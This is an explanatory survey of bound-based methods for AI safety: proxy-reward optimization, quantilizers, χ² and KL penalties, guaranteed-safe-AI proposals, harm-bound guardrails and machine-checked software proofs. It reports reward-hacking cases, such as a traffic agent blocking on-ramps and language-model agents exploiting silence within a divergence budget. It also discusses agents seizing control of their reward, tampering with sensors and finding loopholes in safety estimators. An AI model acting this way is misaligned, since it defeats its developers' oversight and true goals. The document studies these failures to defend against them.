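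In 2020, Michael Tschannen and colleagues found that looser bounds could also lead to more useful representations than tighter ones. They studied methods that train an encoder by maximizing a lower bound on the mutual information between its outputs for different views of the same image. They attributed the success of these methods largely to the design of the encoder and of the bound's estimator, since mutual information alone does not determine whether a representation is useful.

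### What the repairs have in common

The main fixes add to the objective a quantity that optimizing the bound had reduced. This quantity is the cancellation of errors for majority votes, the agreement between labelling rules for domain adaptation, and the information in the latent variable for VAEs. The work on gradient noise instead improves how a bound is optimized, without adding a missing quantity.

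How well such a repair works depends on whether developers can measure the missing quantity. They can estimate shared errors from labelled examples, and minimizing the tandem bound removed nearly all the harm. They can compute a VAE's rate, but must decide how much information the latent code should carry. In domain adaptation, they can't measure the disagreement between labelling rules without target labels, so they must rely on assumptions about it.

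## Optimizing bounds on reward and on policy change

An agent trained by reinforcement learning takes actions and collects rewards, and its policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. The true target here is the reward developers really want, such as a patient's good health. They can rarely write this true reward down, so they train the agent on a proxy reward. Some methods maximize a lower bound on the true reward, and others limit how far the agent's policy may move from one that people already trust.

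### A proxy that is accurate everywhere

Suppose the proxy is never more than ε away from the true reward, whatever the agent does. The proxy minus ε is then a lower bound on the true reward, and its gap is between 0 and 2ε for every policy. Subtracting ε doesn't change which policy scores highest, so by the gap inequality, the policy that maximizes the proxy earns at most 2ε less per step than the best policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10 per step.

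The gap inequality compares only two policies, so a weaker condition is enough. The proxy must not underestimate the best policy's average reward, or overestimate the chosen policy's, by more than ε. If the same condition holds with a human's policy in place of the best one, the agent does at most 2ε worse than the human.

Overestimates are hard to avoid because optimization tends to select them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The two agree well when all cars drive as people do. But an agent trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The proxy then overestimates the true reward by so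 much that only a large ε covers this case.

A low average error does not prevent such failures. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 responses. The proxy is exact for 999 of them, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The last response is worth 0, but the proxy gives it a score of 1. The average error is 0.001, yet an agent that maximizes the proxy picks the last response and gets 0 instead of 0.9.

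### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that maximizes proxy reward. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people do in the same task, ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, illustrates the danger of maximizing with an AI system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

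Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and c(a) a cost that the proxy leaves out and that is never negative. The bound on the quantilizer's expected cost takes two steps:

1. Sampling from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's expected cost.

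A quantilizer limits the probability of harmful actions even if developers don't know which actions are harmful. If one in 100,000 human trading plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes a crash at most once in 1,000 plans, whereas a maximizer might choose such a plan every time. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if every plan that would cause a crash is in the top 1%.

Optimizing a bound gives a lower proxy reward than optimizing the proxy directly. Suppose the proxy scores of trusted actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the expected hidden cost of a trusted action is 0.05. Subtracting the highest possible cost from the average score gives a lower bound on true performance.

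| q | Average proxy score | Highest expected cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

Going from 10% to 1% adds less than one standard deviation to the score but multiplies the possible harm by ten. A developer who maximizes the guarantee would choose 10% here and give up any improvement the proxy correctly identifies beyond a typical action in the top 10%.

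*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better worst case than quantilization when the proxy can only overstate performance. The guarantee fails if the proxy can also understate it. Suppose 90% of trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the 10% with the highest scores have a hidden harm of 9. The trusted distribution's average hidden harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 10% causes a harm of 9 every time. Carey also proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee if hidden benefits and harms are unlimited.

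Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. For example, an agent rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on true reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. In the pinball task, the only one where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee assumes exact sampling, whereas Carey trained networks to imitate the best recorded games. The top tenth of the 380 pinball games is only 38 games.

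*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, which the paper sets at 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupt states. If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. If at least 10% of all states pass it, at most a tenth of those are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that maximizes observed reward might get no true reward. The paper speculates that in one of its examples an agent would have to give up about 20% of the observed reward to choose among many winning policies.

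Choosing q requires some knowledge of how reliable the proxy is. The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests deriving q from a bound on the proxy's average error on new data from the trusted distribution. A loose bound leads to a cautious agent, and the post concedes that the method would strongly limit what agents can do until developers have much better ways to learn what people value. A commenter adds that almost any limit on a policy is optimal for some set of possible errors in the reward, so the value of a limit depends on whether that set resembles the errors that occur in practice.

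### A bound from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a proxy's errors by its correlation with the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. On other states and actions, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

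Their bound also needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits, with later ones usually counting less. The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages over the new policy's visits how many times more often it makes each visit than the base policy does, and subtracts 1. It is zero for the base policy itself and 9 for a policy that makes all its visits ten times as often. If gains over the base policy are measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, the bound is

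true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

When both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error under the new policy to √χ². Subtracting the largest possible error from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

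With a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 is guaranteed a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.3 and χ² to 4, the guarantee falls to 0.125. At a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 9, it is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that visits states the base policy never reaches.

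To maximize the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' visits, and use its output to estimate χ². They subtract a penalty from the proxy reward wherever the new policy visits much more often than the base policy does. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

The usual penalty for language models, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action, can miss harm that builds up. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the choice of action, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. KL also rises slowly when the new policy takes an action that the old one very rarely took. An action that has become 100 times as likely counts for about 4.6 in the KL divergence and about 100 in χ².

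The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the tomato task, a robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants look watered from there. For the language model, a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a small one is the proxy. Penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent in this case.

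| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
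| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In every experiment, training on the proxy alone gave very poor results, while adding the χ² penalty on visits improved on the base policy. For glucose, almost all the advantage over the usual penalty came from penalizing visits instead of actions, and using χ² instead of KL added little. For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the spread between KL runs.

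Optimizing a bound helped here partly because the raw proxy could overstate the true reward without limit. The bound is also exact at the base policy, where both gains and the divergence are zero. Any policy change that raises the bound above zero must therefore improve the true reward, as in a majorize-minimize step. How much optimizing the bound can help depends on whether much better policies lie near the base policy. Training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward for traffic and glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic.

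The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments, because they only estimate χ². Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO updated its discriminator too few times, so the discriminator underestimated how unusual some states were. The agent still visited states that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues also object that the ORPO results used the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers could not measure in practice.

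Their own method maximizes the lowest true reward consistent with the correlation, which gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example above, the guarantee for the policy with a χ² of 1 rises from 0.375 to 0.458, while the guarantee for the policy with a χ² of 4 hardly changes. Across the traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model tasks, the new method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO, and the two methods had similar true rewards. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it optimizes worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues left out trajectories that reached states the base policy had never visited, where the worst case has no limit, and reported the frequency of such states separately. The discriminator found no such states in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed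 them.

### Average error and language models

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to improve a language model's answers. The model writes N responses, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. No response becomes more than N times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's bound applies with N in place of 1/q. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. With N = 100, the method returns such a response about 1% of the time, and with N = 10,000, about 63% of the time.

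In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem when developers know only the reward model's average error. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error over responses from the base model. For any policy, let C be the average, over the policy's own responses, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base model. C equals χ² plus 1. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as before, the reward model's estimate of the policy's average reward is off by at most ε√C. The policy's average score minus ε√C is therefore a lower bound on its average true reward.

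By the gap inequality, maximizing this lower bound loses at most 2ε√C compared with any other policy, where C is the value for that other policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because for any method and any base model that allows a C of 16 or more, there are rewards for which the loss is at least ε√C/4. If the best policy has a C of 100 and ε is 0.1, this minimum loss is 0.25, on a reward scale that may run only from 0 to 1. A small average error can therefore still allow a large loss when good responses are rare under the base model.

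Best-of-N sampling does worse than this limit in some cases, even with the best N. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its loss can be as high as ε^(2/3), so an error of 0.001 may lead to a loss of around 0.01 instead of 0.001. Increasing N makes good responses more likely to appear but also gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad one.

Their alternative subtracts a χ² penalty from the score. It finds the best distribution of responses under this objective and samples from it approximately by accepting or rejecting the model's responses. Drawing more responses improves the approximation without changing the target distribution, so the guarantee never weakens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the alternative did not fall. The best penalty strength depends on ε and C, which developers may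 not know, though Huang and colleagues report that tuning is easier because a large N does no harm.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Developers can also train on the proxy and stop before further training lowers the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) represents each policy by a vector of how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's reward is the dot product of this vector and a vector of rewards, so a reward function corresponds to a direction. The stopping method requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

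At first, training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible in the environment, for instance because it can't take one action more than 100% of the time. Training then moves the policy along the edge, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. The angle between this movement and the true reward's direction can be as large as φ + θ, so the true reward is guaranteed not to fall only while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees.

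Developers can check this condition without knowing the true reward. The proxy gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, and φ + θ reaches 90 degrees when cos φ falls to sin θ. Training should therefore stop when this gain falls to 50% of its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or to 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, training to the end did no harm, so stopping early could not help. The true reward never fell with the rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller for small angles.

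If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data used to learn the reward. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential.

### A small divergence from an imitator

Quantilizers and divergence penalties both need a trusted policy to compare with. For a language model, the closest available substitute is usually a network trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping an agent close to this network does not keep its behavior close to that of people.

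Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because its data can't rule the action out. An agent that always takes this action has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. The quantilizer's bound has the same weakness. With q = 10%, a quantilizer that samples from the imitator could take the harmful action 1% of the time, which is ten times the imitator's rate, whereas one that sampled from the human distribution would never take it.

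Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that people will go on behaving as before. Another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event, then switch to maximizing the agent's reward. Both explanations fit the data equally well until the event occurs. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, an agent can behave as the second explanation predicts with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it continues.

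More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened remain possible. The result matters for safety if policies with near-maximal reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is likely for advanced agents that could seize control of their own reward.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, also tested part of the argument. Each agent played a teacher in a written conversation and got more reward when another program classified the student's replies as positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies. The program classified these as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

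Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model above the agent with a 10-nat budget in 84.7% of cases and above the agent with a 20-nat budget in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were at least as frequent, so a low divergence per word does not rule out this behavior.

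A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to follow a pattern that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that teachers fall silent like this even that often in real conversations, but they did not measure the rate. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its imitator doesn't rule out, but not that policies with nearly the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

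They propose making the measured divergence a sound bound. Their pessimistic imitator keeps every explanation of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the divergence from the imitator limits both. When the explanations disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help.

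Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the collection might not include the true explanation.

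## Proposals to certify AI systems as safe

Some researchers want developers to prove, before deploying a powerful AI system, that its probability of causing serious harm is below a stated limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
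- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur, or a sound upper bound on the probability of one. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that approaches an upper bound as the computer runs longer. Such an estimate may still be too low when developers stop the computation, so it isn't strictly a bound.

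### The premises and the objections

The argument for certification starts from the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can support only weak numerical claims. The paper suggests that a car with a million test miles and no interventions probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, so 95% confidence requires about three million miles without an intervention. The claim also assumes that conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to self-driving cars.

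The next premise is that developers can build a good enough world model. The model doesn't have to predict everything. For human behaviour, for example, it can list a range of things people might do, and the verifier checks that the specification holds for all of them. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, developers could hardly get accurate enough data about initial conditions to derive strong guarantees.

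Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three replies. One is that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With 10,000 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of one in a million.

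Another reply is that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI needs to predict the results of only the plan it chooses, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that the verifier might approve. The last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Making them explicit is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will be strong enough to yield a useful bound.

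Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued instead in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that developers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. This works for software and machines, but nobody designs the people and organisms they affect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker said that some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this point, acknowledging that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

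Developers can avoid modeling the human body by narrowing the specification. One of the paper's near-term examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine. It gives no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

The third premise is that developers can write an adequate specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that any measurable stand-in for it may fail under strong optimization. Where a system's parts are hard to specify, they suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For a self-driving car, "avoid collisions" is easier to formalize than "recognize pedestrians correctly". They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the system complies, an optimizer has no reason to continue, whereas it always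 has one under a reward function with no upper limit.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour is difficult in principle, not just in practice. One of Young's results is that checking the meaning of a system's outputs is NP-complete for the system itself, even in simplified forms of the problem. This result doesn't rule out proofs for systems built to be checkable, just as verifiers can certify many images even though exact verification is NP-hard.

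The remaining premise is that someone can produce the proofs. In 2024, proofs for even modest programs took years of specialist work, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. This premise has held up best, because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs on a large scale. However, better theorem proving does not provide the missing biological knowledge or a definition of harm.

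### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to build such a system. The project's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

The programme's director describes two changes to the plan in a revised thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). First, AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialized models to building open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. In an interview ARIA published in 2025, the programme's leadership said it would probably have selected no team for the cancelled work, because it expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Second,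 international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

The first applications of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme are in cybersecurity. The *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids, clinical trials and other physical systems, and expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will need to take only the specifications and the assumptions around them on trust.

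### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a verifier that works while the AI system is running. Before each action, the verifier computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a limit.

The method considers many theories of how the world works. Each has a weight, which is its probability given the data so far, and each predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so averaging the predictions isn't safe, since the true theory may be in a minority that predicts disaster. Taking the highest prediction of any theory is safe but would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues take the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible:

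1. If one of the theories generates the data, its weight is unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.
2. Choose a number α smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight. Rank the theories by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list.
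3. The highest harm probability on the list is then at least as high as the true one.

Suppose that three theories started with equal weights and now stand as follows.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% |
| B | 17% | 4% |
| C | 3% | 60% |

The weighted average is 3.3%. For 90% confidence, α must be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. With α = 0.02, all three theories stay on the list and the bound is 60%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would block the action. If theory A is true, that guardrail blocks a useful action with a 1% risk. With α = 0.1, theory C drops out and the bound falls to 4%, so the guardrail would allow the action, but the method then guarantees less than 70% confidence.

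The gap between the bound and the true probability is therefore largest where plausible theories disagree, as they often will about unfamiliar actions. This guardrail pushes an agent towards well-understood actions, whether or not they are the safest.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and every reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is about the average reward of a typical game's best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An agent plays up to 25 rounds, learning about the hidden list as it goes.

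There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the theories' predictions, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. The experiment thus clearly shows that the guarantee reduces reward, but it shows no advantage over averaging at settings where the agent could still do useful work.

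The guarantee was also misleadingly loose. At larger values of α, the computed figure equaled or exceeded the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but it was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, for which an underestimate would have mattered less.

The method can guard against sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts harm, and another predicts only whether sensors will record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so both remain on the list if α is small enough. If disabling the sensors is itself harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

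All of this assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start and that a computer can calculate the weights. For a realistic system, a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and the result would no longer be a sound bound. One open problem that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues list is how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator. In 2025, Bengio and a larger group proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty instead of pursuing goals. It could serve as such a guardrail. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded that year, is working on it. The proposal is a research plan and doesn't include a harm bound for a working system.

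### Safety tests that can reject every model

Another approach needs only data about the behaviour to be avoided, not a world model. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues described in *Science* a family of algorithms that may return "no solution found" instead of a model. The user defines a measure of unwanted behaviour, a limit on it and an acceptable probability of error, δ. The algorithm splits the data in two and trains a candidate model on one part. It uses the other part to compute an upper bound on the unwanted behaviour that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and returns the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. The researchers applied this to predicting students' grades without gender bias and to adjusting insulin doses.

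Suppose a model must cause harm in at most 1% of cases, with δ = 5%. A test that allows no failures needs 299 cases, because a model with a harm rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of passing all of them. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail this test 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures would reject fewer good models.

These algorithms use the bound both as an objective and as a test. During training, they predict whether the candidate will pass the test and favor models that should. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the final test uses data that had no influence on training. Fresh data would not fix the misalignment detector discussed earlier, which can be wrong about a whole class of models no matter how many cases it is given.

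In 2025, Thomas and other researchers applied the method to training language models from human feedback. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the harm model, to score harmfulness. They then trained the language model to be helpful while keeping its harm score under a limit stricter than the real one, which left a margin for the final test against the real limit. They did this with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee applies to harm as the harm model scores it, so training can still favour harmful responses that the harm model scores too low.

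If developers retrain until a model passes, one that exceeds the harm limit can eventually pass by chance. Suppose every model they produce has a harm rate just above the 1% limit and each is tested on a fresh set of 299 cases. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so after 20 attempts there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. Repeated attempts mostly let through models slightly above the limit, because a model with a harm rate of 5% has about one chance in five million of passing a single test.

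Developers can correct for repeated attempts by deciding in advance how many to allow and dividing δ by that number. Allowing 20 attempts raises the number of cases only from 299 to 597. The correction also works if every attempt uses the same cases, provided that developers learn only that a model failed. If they learn which cases it failed, they can train the next model on those cases, and it may pass without being any safer on new ones.

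A sound proof has no probability of error, so repeated attempts at certification can't eventually pass a system that violates the specification. A system that passes may still satisfy the specification in a way its developers didn't want.

### What machine-checked software proofs cover

The largest proofs about real systems concern ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the startup Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input would make such a test fail.

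According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. They model each program as running on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

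Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, so a small program called a kernel checks every step instead. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A user of these libraries may want more than the proofs establish.

| What a user may want | What the proofs cover |
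|---|---|
| No crashes or memory errors | Yes, through the 239 entry points and for inputs under 64 MB |
| Correct results | Only where a test contains an assertion about them |
| Safety in functions that no fuzz test calls | No |
| Safety with several threads | No |
| The same guarantee for a program compiled for another processor | No |

A program can swap the day and month in every date, or accept every password, without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such errors as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

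A program that exits immediately on every input also satisfies the no-crash property, much as a constant classifier would satisfy a robustness property. When Claude changed a library's code before proving it safe, the no-crash proof alone could not show that the library still worked correctly. Checking that requires ordinary tests, human review or a fuller specification. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the targets that needed no changes, which don't have this problem.

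Fuller specifications exist for some programs. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. Such a proof checks that the results are right, but it was possible because engineers had already specified what the results should be.

Other work reduces what users must assume about the machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

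Specialists in verification see the same shift that Ammann expects. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formal verification".

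These proofs can make the software around an AI model harder to attack or escape from, which is one aim of ARIA's projects, but none of them limits what the model itself will do. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a way to go further, using an automated method that turns what a small network has learned into ordinary code. In a toy example, the network had learned to add, and the researchers proved that the extracted code adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the code, so developers would have to deploy the code instead of the network. Nobody has shown how to do this for a large language model.

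### Short proofs and estimates without a guarantee

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the researchers behind Anthropic's software proofs, had earlier tried to prove properties of neural networks directly. In 2024, they and their colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a short list. They then compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the networks' accuracy.

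The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof's length grows exponentially with the length of the list. With numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million lists of four and more than a quadrillion lists of nine. A shorter proof must cover many lists at once, using an explanation of how the network works, and whatever the explanation leaves out makes the bound looser. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds.

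The main obstacle was patternless noise in the weights. Suppose an output contains 1,000 small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are effectively random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A short proof can't check every sign, so it must allow for a total of 10. Interval bounds lose precision in the same way.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, accepts a weaker result to avoid this. In 2022, its researchers proposed heuristic estimates, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the example, such an estimate would put the total near zero, with a typical deviation of 0.3. If someone then pointed out that certain inputs make all the signs agree, the estimate would change.

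Such an estimate can be realistic where a proof gives a useless bound, but it can be wrong in either direction. This matters if developers train on the estimate. Random errors have no tendency to be correlated, but an optimizer rewarded for a low estimate of harm may find weights whose errors are correlated in a way the estimate misses. Training on the estimate may therefore reward models for being hard to analyse, whereas training on a sound bound mainly rewards them for being easy to analyse.

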